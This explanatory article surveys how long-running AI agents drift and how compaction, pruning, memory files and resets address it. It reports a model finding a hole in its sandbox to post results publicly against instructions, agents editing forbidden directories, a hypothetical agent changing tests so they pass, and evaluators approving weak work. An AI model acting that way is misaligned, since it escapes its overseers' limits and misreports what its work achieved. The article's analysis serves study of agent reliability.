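# Context compaction, summarization and fresh restarts as remedies for drift in long-running AI agents

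## What is long-trajectory drift, and why might a shorter context help?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps using tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a web search. During a long task, an agent can drift, meaning that its behavior gradually departs from its original instructions or from how it behaved at the start. It may break a rule that it kept for the first hour, repeat an attempt that has already failed, or give up on a problem that it can usually solve. The usual remedies shorten the agent's context, which is all the text that the model receives when it produces its next output, or empty it and start again.

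### The agent loop

An agent's context grows with each tool call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this happens in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, which is the software around the model, sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a final message for the user or a request to run a tool. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the request and the result to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt to the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final message.

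Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in how a program reads dates, without changing anything in the tests folder. The agent opens the file that handles dates, and the harness appends its 400 lines to the context. The agent then runs the tests, which adds 60 lines of output showing three failures. It rewrites one function, and the edit is added to the context too. It runs the tests again, which adds another 60 lines, now showing two failures. After these four steps, the context holds the programmer's request, an outdated copy of the file, the edit, and two different test reports, the first of which is out of date.

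Text stays in an agent's context until something removes it. In Codex, each prompt is an exact prefix of the next, and Bolin explains that this is deliberate because it lets OpenAI's servers reuse earlier computation. He adds that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it answers the user, and so exhaust the context window, the most text that a model can take. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next averaged 154 turns and 8 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem on SWE-rebench, a collection of software problems. That is about 52,000 tokens per turn, so the total presumably counts the history again each time the model receives it.

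An input of this kind is an odd document, unlike a book, a server log or a discussion between programmers. It begins with the general instructions, the tool definitions, a note on permissions and the user's request, which may be two sentences long. The next several hundred pages contain file listings, error messages, commands, near-identical test reports and successive versions of the same code. They also include the model's own reasoning, much of it about ideas that it later dropped.

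Another difference is length. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out in its guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* that short sequences are typically more common than long ones in training data, so models have less experience with connections across a whole long context. The guide gives no figures, and the claim is probably becoming less true because developers now also train models on long agent runs. Most thinking on the subject still starts from this claim.

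### What drift looks like

The simplest form of drift is forgetting an instruction, where the agent stops acting on words that are still in its context. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), a study of goal drift, gives the example of a coding agent with permission to modify only certain files. The agent keeps to those files at first, then gradually extends its edits to forbidden directories. Recent systems have this problem too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), an account of a model built to work alone for very long periods, reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs.

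That account also describes a failure that looks like drift but may have little to do with it. The model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. It instead followed a benchmark's instructions, spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (the barrier meant to confine it), and published the results on the public site GitHub. OpenAI attributes this to persistence, since earlier models gave up when they met the same barrier. A shorter context would not obviously help with a model that is too willing to work around obstacles.

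Agents also repeat themselves. An O'Reilly article by Breunig quotes the technical report on Google's Gemini 2.5, which describes an agent playing Pokémon. Once its context had grown well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. The report calls this observation anecdotal. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of agent failures, cites a benchmark in which coding agents increasingly reread files and repeated failed tool calls as the conversation lengthened.

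A third form is switching goals, and here there is an exact measure. Arike and colleagues put models in charge of a simulated investment fund with an assigned goal, for example to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it held, and then exposed them to news and emails that favored profit. The researchers calculated what share of the available budget went into stocks that fit the assigned goal. They did this once for a run without pressure (φ_b) and once for the run with pressure (φ_e). The drift score is

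φ_b − φ_e, or 0 if φ_e is the larger.

An agent that invests 80% of its budget according to its goal when left alone, but 60% under pressure, has a drift score of 0.2. A separate score measures drift by omission, which occurs when an agent has finished a temporary assignment to make money and should return to its original goal, but fails to sell the stocks that no longer fit. All four models in the study drifted to some degree, though the best agent kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting when the prompt stated the goal forcefully. The models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones. The measure remains more useful because it compares an agent's behavior under pressure with its behavior when left alone, which requires no judgment about the model's "real" goals.

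The last form is stopping early, which is easy to mistake for a sign that the question was too hard. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, ran four large open models on questions that require long web searches. As the runs grew longer, the models more often gave up or offered a wrong answer while expressing uncertainty in their reasoning, long before they had filled their context windows. On one benchmark, 58.2% of GLM-4.7's runs ended in one of these two ways. These endings were also common among its failed runs on questions it usually answered correctly, so lack of ability cannot explain all of them. Telling the model to keep searching lowered the figure only to 57.8%.

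### Context rot

Drift concerns an agent's conduct over a whole trajectory, the sequence of its actions and their results. A simpler effect, context rot, can appear even when a model answers a single question. The model loses accuracy as its input grows, even though the input still contains the facts it needs. The database company Chroma popularized the term with *Context Rot* (2025), which tested 18 models on deliberately easy tasks, such as copying out a series of repeated words. When the researchers increased the length of the input but kept the difficulty constant, performance became less reliable.

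Longer inputs can reduce a model's accuracy even when it can find the relevant passage. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking models to recite the relevant text as well as use it. When irrelevant text brought the input to 30,000 tokens, the small model Llama-3.1-8B could recite 970 of 1,000 exam questions without error, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than with short inputs. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank spaces, and when the researchers masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. In the masked condition, only the distance between the evidence and the question had changed.

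The effect varies between models. With blank filler, GPT-4o lost about seven points on a set of school mathematics problems, while a Gemini model gained six to nine points on the same set. All of these models are now old, and the experiments did not involve agents. They do show that a fact or rule can remain unchanged in a long context and still influence the output less than it would in a short one, so it would not be surprising if agents forgot some instructions as their context grew.

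### An early remedy: the Bing turn limit

Microsoft saw a version of this problem before agents were widely used. In February 2023 it launched a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot that ran on an OpenAI language model. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week of testing, Microsoft reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or be provoked into responses outside its intended tone. Microsoft suspected this happened because long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes took on the user's tone. It suggested it might add a tool to refresh the context or start from scratch.

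Microsoft soon limited Bing chat users to five turns per session and 50 per day, according to its update *The new Bing & Edge*. A turn was one question and one reply, and after the fifth the user had to begin a new topic with an empty context. Two months later, *The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft's document on the product's safeguards, listed the turn limit as its measure against "conversational drift".

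Microsoft had raised the limit in steps to 20 turns per session by the time gHacks published *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*, after changes that included a tagging system to help the model keep track of who had said what. It raised the limit again on June 1, 2023, to 30 turns per session and 300 per day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*. Microsoft published no measurements that separate the effect of short sessions from that of the other changes. But if the tags did help, part of the problem was how the conversation history was laid out, and this problem only showed when the history was long.

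### The argument from familiar inputs

The general case for shortening an agent's context, which the Bing limit applied in its crudest form, goes roughly like this:

1. A language model behaves most predictably on inputs that resemble those in its training.
2. A trajectory of several hundred steps no longer resembles them.
3. This unfamiliarity is what causes the agent's behavior to drift.
4. A short context, with the instructions, a brief description of the current state and a few recent steps, lies nearer to what the model saw in training.
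5. Therefore, replacing the long history with such a context should restore the model's usual behavior.

Engineers have four main ways to act on this. Compaction replaces older history with a shorter text, usually a model-written summary, and the agent then continues working. Pruning deletes or masks parts of the history, mainly old tool output, by a fixed rule and without rewriting anything. A memory file keeps notes outside the context that the agent writes and can reread later. A reset empties the context and starts a new run from the instructions, the files and a handoff note from the previous run.

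The argument is plausible, but two of its premises are much weaker than the others. One is that unfamiliarity causes the drift. Some evidence supports this. When OpenAI trained its long-running model to remember instructions on long runs, the model stayed aligned for longer, as we would expect if the training had made such runs more familiar. But OpenAI gives no figures, and the training could have had the same result by teaching a skill unrelated to familiarity.

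A rival explanation is that drift comes from a habit learned in training. A model trained to predict text learns that documents tend to go on as they began, so a history full of one kind of action makes more of the same likely. On this view, drift depends on which pattern the context contains. Arike and colleagues found that goal drift correlated with a growing tendency to match patterns in the context. The search experiments also fit this explanation. Xia and colleagues found that, among runs of similar length, those with more failed attempts in their history generally ended more often with the agent giving up or giving an uncertain wrong answer.

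Alternatively, the decline may be mostly arithmetic. If each step succeeds independently with probability r, a task of H steps succeeds with probability r^H. At r = 0.98, that gives 82% for 10 steps and 13% for 100, although the agent is no worse at the hundredth step than at the first. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, argues that the number of steps drives the decline and reports that shortening the context made success fall faster as tasks grew longer. This is relevant but weak evidence, because the tasks were artificial and the models were small or dated. The paper's projections also don't follow from its formula. It reports an average r of 0.61 and projects 42% success at eight steps, but 0.61^8 is about 2%. Accuracy per step also fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last, so arithmetic alone cannot explain the whole decline.

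The other weak premise is that a summary is a familiar kind of input. A short prose account of a job does resemble many documents, such as bug reports and shift handover notes. But after compaction the model has to continue work it has no record of doing, using a text that may appear where a user's message normally would. Some compacted histories are not readable prose. Bolin explains that Codex at first used an ordinary summary as the new input, and now uses a list that includes an encrypted item meant to preserve the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. Outsiders cannot inspect that item, and there is no reason to assume it resembles ordinary training text.

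### Fidelity and correction

One might want either fidelity or correction from a shorter context. Fidelity is how closely behavior after compaction matches what the same model would have done with the full history. Correction is how far behavior after compaction or a reset returns to what the original instructions call for. The two goals coincide while the agent is on course, but once it has drifted, acting as it would have with the full history no longer means following the original instructions.

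In the coding agent example, the agent leaves the tests folder alone for 140 steps. After several failed repairs, it changes one of the tests so that the test passes, and by step 200 it has changed four. The context is now nearly full, so the harness compacts it. An accurate summary will record that four tests now match the new date format and that two remain. The model reads this and changes the last two, exactly as it would have done with the full history, so fidelity is perfect but there is no correction. If the harness had started a new run from the programmer's original request, the agent might well have restored the four files and gone back to the bug, which would be good correction with very poor fidelity.

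Putting the rule back into the context may not stop the drift, because the context still contains a record of work that ignores the rule. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that recent agents held firmly to their goal under pressure in a simulated stock market. When the researchers started the same agents from the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued its drift and did not return to the goal. A summary can also pass on errors. The Gemini report that Breunig quotes describes false information about the game getting into the goals and summary in the agent's context, where it could take a very long time to undo.

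Developers have mostly designed compaction to preserve the context faithfully. Anthropic describes it as a way to distill a context "in a high-fidelity manner", so that the agent can continue with minimal loss of performance. This is the right aim if the agent hasn't drifted, but a harness generally can't detect whether it has. Codex, for example, compacts when the number of tokens passes a threshold, regardless of what the agent is doing.

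## How are histories summarized and tool output pruned?

Compaction and pruning usually start when an agent's context reaches a set number of tokens, but only compaction needs a model to write new text.

### One compaction, step by step

Most harnesses compact in roughly the same way, and Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, give a convenient notation for it. Just before step t of a task, the agent's context is the history

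h_t = (I, a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, …, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1}).

Here I stands for the instructions (the system prompt and the task). Each a is an action (the model's whole output at one step), and each o is the observation returned, such as a file listing or a test report. The list stops at step t − 1 because the model has not yet produced a_t.

A compaction then goes as follows:

1. The harness compares the length of the history with a fixed limit, L_trigger. If |h_t| ≥ L_trigger, it holds the agent back from step t.
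2. It adds a summarizing prompt, q_comp, to the end of the history. The RECAP prompt tells the model that the task has paused and that it should write a handoff summary without calling any tools.
3. The model reads the whole history and the prompt, and writes the summary m_t. In symbols, m_t ~ π_θ(· | h_t ⊕ q_comp), where π_θ is the model with its weights θ, and ⊕ joins two texts. The sign ~ means that the summary is a random sample, so the same model could write a different one from the same history.
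4. The harness builds the compacted history, h̃_t = (I, m_t, a_{t−k}, o_{t−k}, …, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1}), and the agent takes step t from there.

After compaction, the model's input contains only the instructions word for word, the summary, and the last k steps word for word. Keeping recent steps helps because the agent is often in the middle of something, and a summary can easily omit the line number or error message it needs next. In the RECAP experiments k is 1, so the only step kept word for word is the agent's latest action and its result.

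Fidelity is how closely the model's behavior given h̃_t matches its behavior given h_t. Jiang and colleagues train models to increase this fidelity.

Harnesses also differ in how they present the summary to the model. In RECAP, the summary appears in a new user message that attributes it to another agent, although the same model wrote it. The default prompt in *Compaction*, from Anthropic's developer documentation, instead treats the model as the transcript's author and asks it for a summary that will let it continue.

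### Repeated compaction

A long task goes through compaction many times. At the second compaction, the history consists of the instructions, the first summary, the few steps that the harness kept, and the steps since then. The model summarizes all of this, and the new summary replaces the old one. The new summary's account of the early steps is therefore based only on the first summary.

Suppose a model has a context window of 200,000 tokens and the harness compacts at 180,000. The instructions take up 6,000 tokens, each step adds 2,500, and a summary takes 4,000. The harness keeps the last four steps (10,000 tokens) word for word.

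- The first compaction comes after (180,000 − 6,000) / 2,500 ≈ 70 steps.
- The rebuilt context has 6,000 + 4,000 + 10,000 = 20,000 tokens.
- Each later compaction comes after another (180,000 − 20,000) / 2,500 = 64 steps.

A 1,000-step task goes through about 15 compactions, the last near step 966. Without compaction, it would need a context of about 2.5 million tokens, more than twelve times the window. The harness has to compact before the window is full, because the summarizing prompt and the summary must also fit in it.

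A detail from the first few steps that still matters at the end has to survive all 15 summaries. If each summary independently had a 95% chance of keeping it, its chance of surviving them all would be 0.95^15, or about 46%. Real summaries don't lose details at random, since a model tends to keep repeating whatever an earlier summary marked as important, but small losses still compound.

Some harnesses try to limit this rewriting. Inspect, a model-testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), looks for an existing summary and summarizes only the content from that point on, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. Anthropic's compaction instead summarizes the whole transcript, including earlier summaries, according to the company's guide *Context engineering* (He, 2026).

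### The length of a summary

The 4,000-token summary in the example is fairly realistic, and a longer history would not necessarily produce a much longer summary. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, summarize inputs of different lengths from a set of questions about Wikipedia articles and a set of long dialogues. As the input grew 48-fold, from 2,048 to 98,304 tokens, the average summary grew only about threefold, from 981 to 3,015 tokens. Its share of the input's length fell from 48% to 3%.

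The researchers also varied the prompt, asking for anything from a concise summary to a very detailed one, and concluded that this made no significant difference to the summary's length. Their figures don't fully support that conclusion. When gpt-oss-120B summarized 96,000-token inputs about Wikipedia articles, asking for more detail increased the length of its summaries from 0.79% of the input (roughly 800 tokens) to 4.16% (roughly 4,000 tokens), though even the longer summaries were still much shorter than the input.

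Cim and colleagues suggest that models learn a typical summary length from training data in which most summaries are no longer than a page. The RECAP results are consistent with this and suggest that training can change the length. On one benchmark, summaries averaged 1,146 tokens after ordinary training on task success. When Jiang and colleagues added a further training signal, the average fell to 468 tokens, and when they added a different one instead, it rose to 1,788.

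Summaries of long inputs also varied widely between runs. Cim and colleagues had each model summarize the same input ten times with the same prompt, then divided the standard deviation of the summary lengths by their mean. Depending on the model, this ratio was between 20% and 34% for inputs of 4,000 tokens and between 43% and 172% for inputs of 96,000 tokens. The summaries of the longer inputs also resembled each other less in content. The inputs contained no tool calls, and the models are not the ones used in the leading coding agents, so the exact figures may not apply to those agents. Still, a harness that waits to summarize until the context is nearly full does so at the lengths where this study found the most variation.

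Their remedy is to divide the history into blocks and summarize them in parallel. Each call receives the history up to the end of its block but summarizes only that block, and the harness joins the results. With blocks of 4,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120B kept between 12% and 34% of the Wikipedia inputs, depending on the prompt. But longer summaries fill the context sooner. If the summary in the example above had 41,000 tokens instead of 4,000, the harness would compact every 49 steps instead of every 64.

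### Pruning

The most common form of pruning clears old tool results. According to He, the harness replaces each old result with a short placeholder but keeps the record of the tool call. The context still shows that the model opened a certain file, and the model can reopen it if it needs the contents. Researchers often call this observation masking, because it removes the observations (tool results) but keeps the actions (tool calls). Trimming is cruder and removes the oldest messages entirely.

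He gives the example of an agent that compares eight review documents on aging research, which total about 329,000 tokens, or about 41,000 each. Once the agent has taken notes on a document, it rarely needs the full text again. Clearing that text frees far more space than removing the agent's own comments would.

Pruning takes less compute than summarizing because it doesn't require a model. A summarizer has to read the whole context while the agent waits. In one of Cim and colleagues' tests with the model gpt-oss-20B, compaction took 8.6% of the total running time when the harness compacted at 96,000 tokens, and 51.3% when it compacted at 16,000 tokens and therefore much more often.

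Pruning can force a server to redo work, because it can reuse earlier computation only up to the first change in the prompt, as Bolin notes. If the harness clears a tool result near the start of the history, the server has to process everything after it again. Compaction has the same effect, but then leaves the beginning of the context unchanged until the next compaction.

This matters most for methods that delete a little at a time. By default, UK AISI's version of trimming keeps 80% of the messages. In the illustrative example, it would remove about 14 of the first 70 steps and free 35,000 tokens, which the next 14 steps would fill again. A 1,000-step task would need about 67 trims instead of 15 compactions. Anthropic's tool clearing has a setting for the minimum amount to clear, presumably so that the server doesn't reprocess a long context just to free a few hundred tokens.

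The two methods also lose different things. With pruning, a developer knows in advance what will be removed, and the agent can often recover it by running the tool again. In the earlier example of the bug in how a program reads dates, the agent can reopen the source file, but once it has changed the code, rerunning the tests won't reproduce the first report. With a summary, the model decides what to keep, so nobody knows in advance what will be lost. But a good summary can keep the point of a test report in one line ("the third failure occurs only in leap years"), whereas pruning leaves only what the agent wrote about the report at the time.

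Pruning leaves only placeholders and text that the user, the model or a tool produced earlier, so it adds no new claims to the context. A summary is new text and can contain statements that were never in the history.

Clearing tool results isn't enough on its own for a very long task. Suppose that 2,000 of the 2,500 tokens per step in the example are tool output. Each step then leaves 500 tokens of reasoning and tool calls in the context. Even if the harness clears every result, the context holds 12,000 + 500n tokens after n steps and reaches the 180,000-token trigger at step 336. From then on, the harness also has to summarize or trim.

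### Structured eviction

Clearing tool results by age can remove results that later work depends on. *Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) proposes Context Window Lifecycle (CWL), a form of pruning that tracks these dependencies. The agent gets an extra tool for marking the start and end of each stretch of work, or episode, and it gives each episode a type. In an exploratory episode, the agent gathers information, for example by reading files, and ends by writing a short description of what it learned. In an action episode, the agent changes something, and it starts by listing the exploratory episodes that the change relies on. These lists form a dependency graph, with an arrow from each exploratory episode to every action episode that used it.

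The agent with the date bug might start an exploration called "find date parser", read three files and describe what it found. It would then start an action called "rewrite date parser" and list the exploration as a dependency.

When the context exceeds its budget, the harness deletes material by a fixed rule:

1. It takes the oldest completed action episode, because the edits made in it already exist in the files.
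2. If no completed action remains, it takes the oldest exploratory episode. An exploration can't go while an action that relied on it is still in the context, since the model would then see a decision without the grounds for it.
3. It removes the contents of the chosen episode in stages, and stops as soon as the context fits. In an exploration, the model's reasoning goes first. Search results and directory listings go next, then file contents and command output, and finally the rest of the episode.

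The harness never deletes the user's messages or the opening instructions. Semenov and Dorofeev argue that the scheme rules out hallucinations caused by compression, since no model takes part in the deletion. This is true of the deletion itself, but the agent writes a description at the end of each exploration, and when an exploration is fully deleted, only that description remains. The description is in effect a small summary that could be wrong. It may be more reliable than an ordinary summary, because the agent writes it just after the work and about a single piece of the task.

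The scheme also depends on how well the agent labels its work. If the agent fails to declare a dependency, the harness may delete an exploration that a remaining action relied on. Semenov and Dorofeev noticed that some agents explored less thoroughly with CWL and others repeatedly went over the same material. They suspect that the labeling slightly confused the model, but could not confirm this.

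The main test in *Beyond Compaction* used GPT-5.4 on Terminal Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The agent worked through all 89 in a single session with a context limit of 80,000 tokens, and processed more than 80 million tokens in total. Its accuracy averaged 68.25% over five runs, compared with 68.40% in the control condition, where it began each task in a fresh session, a difference of less than one task. On three other benchmarks, the two conditions differed by at most three points, in either direction.

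This control involves no summarizing, so the result can't show that CWL works better than compaction. It is also a weak test of what the agent remembers, because the tasks are independent and the control does just as well while keeping nothing from earlier ones. The test does suggest that the remains of earlier tasks did the agent little harm as long as the context stayed short.

Semenov and Dorofeev compared CWL with summarizing in a small case study, in which the agent did three or four related tasks in each of three software projects. They ran each sequence once with each method. Both methods completed every task without trouble except the last one on the Linux kernel, where both runs had difficulty setting up an emulator and the CWL run got stuck in a loop until a person helped. In an earlier kernel task, the summary described what a new function did but left out code details that the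 agent needed next, so the agent had to search for them again. CWL cost 23% less, but a single run of each sequence is very little evidence.

With a budget of about 50,000 tokens, the agent's accuracy did not measurably fall and costs were up to three times lower than with 120,000 or more, but tasks took up to twice as long because the agent reread files that the harness had deleted. The paper also reports that the 80,000-token limit cut costs by 20% to 70% compared with sessions without a limit, and attributes this to a stable beginning of the context that the server can reuse. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that each deletion invalidates the stored computation for everything after it. The saving may come mostly from sending fewer tokens at each step.

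### Current implementations

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer compaction on their own servers, so developers can turn it on without writing a summarizer. Inspect can use either company's version or its own methods. These options differ mainly in what they keep word for word and whether a developer can read what replaces the rest.

| Method | Default trigger | What stays word for word | What replaces the rest |
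|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, compaction | 150,000 tokens | No earlier messages, unless the developer adds some back | A readable summary |
| He, Anthropic's tool clearing | 100,000 tokens | Everything except old tool results; the last three tool uses stay complete | A short placeholder |
| OpenAI, compaction | The developer chooses | Some earlier items, including user messages | An encrypted item |
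| UK AISI, summary | 90% of the window | System and input messages | A readable summary |
| UK AISI, edit | 90% of the window | Everything except older reasoning and tool results; the last three tool uses stay complete | No new summary |
| UK AISI, trim | 90% of the window | System and input messages, and 80% of the conversation | Nothing |

With Anthropic's default settings, the server drops every message before the summary. In the RECAP notation, k is 0 and I contains only the system prompt, which the developer sends separately with each request. If the user described the task in an ordinary message, the agent then knows the task only from the summary. Developers can avoid this by having the server pause after the summary so they can restore recent messages or a particular instruction. They can also write their own summarizing prompt, but it replaces the default completely, so a developer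 who asks only for code snippets and variable names loses the default's request for the state of the work and the next steps. In Inspect, by contrast, developers can add instructions to the default prompt.

OpenAI's version keeps more of the user's own words but hides the account of the agent's work. According to documentation quoted in a thread on the company's developer forum, *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, all user messages stay verbatim, while a single encrypted item replaces the model's messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool results. The sample output in OpenAI's API reference matches this description, showing a plain-text user message followed by an encrypted item. The company's compaction guide is less specific about what stays, stating that the new context can include items from the old one. It describes the encrypted item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable".

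Codex uses the same kind of item. A developer can only check whether the item preserved a detail, such as the agent's reason for rejecting an approach, by asking the model or watching what it does next. Bolin adds that users of an early version of Codex had to start compaction with a command, but it now happens automatically.

Some information survives compaction because the software copies it directly instead of relying on a summary. When OpenAI's server compacts automatically, it saves the definitions of any tools the developer added during the conversation, so the model can keep using them. If the developer requests compaction with an explicit trigger, the resulting item omits those definitions, and the developer must supply them again for the agent to keep access to the tools.

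For most purposes, UK AISI recommends Inspect's automatic setting, which uses the model provider's compaction if there is one and otherwise has a model write a summary. Developers who use the summary setting instead can choose a smaller model than the agent's to write the summary. Every method shortens only the model's input, and Inspect keeps the full history separately. A researcher reviewing a test can therefore see every step the agent took, but if the test used OpenAI's compaction, they cannot see what replaced the earlier steps in the model's input.

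## How do memory files and resets carry work forward?

How well an agent picks up its work after a reset depends heavily on what earlier runs left in their files.

### The reset, step by step

A typical reset goes like this:

1. The harness or the agent chooses a stopping point, ideally just after finishing a piece of work.
2. The agent saves its work and writes a handoff note, which states what it finished, what remains and what to do next.
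3. The harness ends the run and discards the context.
4. The harness starts a new run with the original instructions, word for word.
5. The agent reads the note and the files it needs, and checks that the existing work still functions.
6. It begins the next piece of work.

In the example of the date bug, the handoff note might read:

> I rewrote the date parser. Two tests still fail, both on leap years. I tried a different date library but switched back because the new one ignores time zones. The next step is to fix February 29. Don't change anything in the tests folder.

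In the new run, the agent could work out much of this by opening the source file and running the tests, but not why it had rejected the other library in the previous run, because the code contains no trace of that attempt.

A reset and a compaction differ less than they seem to. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so an agent that continues and one that starts fresh differ only in the text the harness supplies. For developers who write their own compaction, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* describes the simplest design as replacing the whole history with one summary and the user's new message. That is close to a reset with a handoff note. The main difference is that after a reset, the agent gets the original instructions in full and rebuilds its understanding of the work from the files, while after a compaction it relies mostly on the summary.

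### Anthropic's harness for long coding projects

The best-known design of this kind comes from Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025), which compares the problem to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each with no memory of the previous shift. Anthropic had found that compaction alone was not enough. When it ran Claude Opus 4.5 in a loop across many context windows with only a brief request, such as to build a clone of the claude.ai website, the model fell short of a production-quality application in two ways.

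In one failure, the agent tried to build the whole application in a single session and ran out of context partway through a feature, which it left unfinished and undocumented. In the next session, the agent had to guess what had happened and spent much of its time getting the basic application working again. Compaction did not always prevent this, because the summary did not always give clear instructions.

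The other failure came later in a project, when an agent starting a new session saw that a good deal had been built in earlier sessions and declared the job finished.

Anthropic's solution was to give the first session a different prompt from all the others. This first session, which it calls the initializer agent, builds no features. It prepares four things for the sessions that follow:

- **A feature list.** For the claude.ai clone, this had more than 200 entries, such as a user opening a new chat, typing a question and seeing a reply. Each entry has a description, the steps for checking it and a field that records whether it passes. All of them start out as failing.
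- **A progress file**, in which each session logs what it did.
- **A setup script** that later sessions can run.
- **A Git repository.** Git is a version-control system, which stores successive versions of the files with a short message about each change.

Every later session uses the coding prompt. In each one, the agent works on one feature, records what it did, and leaves the code clean enough for another developer to build on. Working on one feature at a time limits how much a session can leave half-done, and a feature list that still has 150 failing entries makes it harder for the agent to mistake early progress for a finished product. According to a write-up of a talk by Anthropic staff (AI Engineer, 2026), the team kept the feature list in JSON, a strict data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite it.

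The list only helps if its entries are accurate, and the agent that marks a feature as passing is usually the one that built it. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* reported that agents tend to praise their own work even when it is obviously mediocre. The system it describes therefore uses a separate agent to test the running application by clicking through it as a user would. At first this evaluator found real problems but talked itself into approving the work anyway, and its prompt had to be revised several times. Later, when the agents built a program for recording and mixing music, the evaluator caught a record button that switched on and off but captured no sound. Without that check, a later session might have seen the feature marked "passing" in the list and never tested it again.

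A simple version of such a harness takes little code. In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani estimates that a developer can build a working long-running agent in an evening with a script and a JSON file. Anthropic's March report mentions a similar approach that developers call the "Ralph Wiggum" method, which uses scripts or hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) to keep an agent working in continuous cycles. Such a script can send the same prompt every time, as long as the prompt directs the agent to files that change as the work proceeds. It also needs a stopping rule, so false entries in the feature list do more harm. If the rule is to stop when every feature passes, a few features wrongly marked as passing will end the unattended project early.

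### Context anxiety

Another reason Anthropic used resets was that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be the limit of its context window. Developers call this behavior "context anxiety", without implying that the model feels anxious.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, described the problem in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025). As the model neared the end of its context window, it summarized its progress unprompted and settled on fixes more quickly. It also took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when plenty of room remained. The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, though its estimates were very precise. An instruction at the start of the prompt was not enough to stop the behavior, so Cognition repeated it at the end.

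Cognition had more success when it enabled a version of the model with a window of one million tokens but never let it use more than 200,000. The model then behaved normally. This suggests that the shortcuts came from the model's estimate of the space it had left, since Cognition had changed the apparent limit but not the history. Context anxiety can therefore look like drift caused by a long and unfamiliar history but have a different cause.

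Anthropic solved the same problem with resets. According to its March report, compaction alone was not enough for Sonnet 4.5 to perform well on long tasks, and resets became essential to the harness. Anthropic explains that compaction does not give the agent a clean slate, so the anxiety can persist.

That explanation is incomplete, because compaction also frees most of the context window. Timing may account for part of the difference. Many harnesses compact only when the context is nearly full, and a model that starts wrapping up earlier may finish its work badly before compaction happens. A session that covers a single feature can end well short of the limit. If timing was the main cause, compacting earlier might have worked as well as a reset. A summary written by a model that is already wrapping up may also understate the remaining work.

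When Anthropic ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the behavior was gone and the resets had become "dead weight", according to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*. The March report says, slightly more cautiously, that Opus 4.5 "largely removed" the behavior. The harness in that report then dropped the resets and ran the agents in one continuous session with automatic compaction. With the next model, Opus 4.6, it also dropped the division into single features, and the building agent still worked coherently for more than two hours.

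These accounts seem to conflict with the November report, in which Opus 4.5 with compaction fell short, but the setups differed. In November the model had only a brief request to work from, whereas in March a planning agent first expanded the request into a full specification, and the agents communicated through files. The written plan and the outside checks may have mattered more than emptying the context. Artem Bredikhin, a practitioner whom InfoQ (2026) quotes, reached a similar view of Anthropic's work. He called every new context window "amnesia" and credited the feature lists, enforced testing, regular commits and setup script with overcoming it.

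This evidence all comes from engineering reports in which companies describe what worked in their own products. Anthropic gives no figures for the tests in which compaction failed and resets succeeded. The March report compares its full harness with a single agent, both using Opus 4.5 and given the same request for a program that makes video games. The harness cost over 20 times as much and produced a game that the author could play, whereas the characters in the single agent's game did not respond to the controls. But the full harness ran without resets, so this comparison concerns the planner and the evaluator. A fair test of resets against compaction would use the same model, tasks, notes and stopping points, and vary only whether the agent continued from a summary or started again from the files.

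Milder forms of the behavior have returned in newer models. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that in very long sessions the model occasionally suggests starting a new session, offers to hand over the work, or cuts its own work short. This happens most often when the harness shows the model a countdown of its remaining tokens. Anthropic advises developers to hide the countdown or add a sentence telling the model that it has ample room. Its suggested prompt for Fable 5.1 also includes an instruction against stopping because the session is long. These fixes are much simpler to apply than a reset.

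Anthropic still recommends resets in some cases, but now because its latest models are very good at working out the state of a project from its files. Its *Prompting best practices*, which covers its current models, advises developers to consider starting a new context window instead of compacting the old one. It recommends telling the agent exactly how to begin: check which folder it is in, read the progress notes, test records and Git log, and run a basic test of the whole program before adding anything.

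### The cost of starting again

Each of those opening steps takes time. Anthropic's March report lists the drawbacks of resetting as extra tokens, delay and a more complicated harness. Rough arithmetic shows how these drawbacks depend on the length of a session.

Suppose the agent in the earlier example starts each session with 10 steps of reading notes and running tests, then works on one feature for 40 steps. It uses a fifth of its steps to find out where the project stands, or 2,000 steps over 200 features. If each feature needed only 10 steps of work, that share would rise to half.

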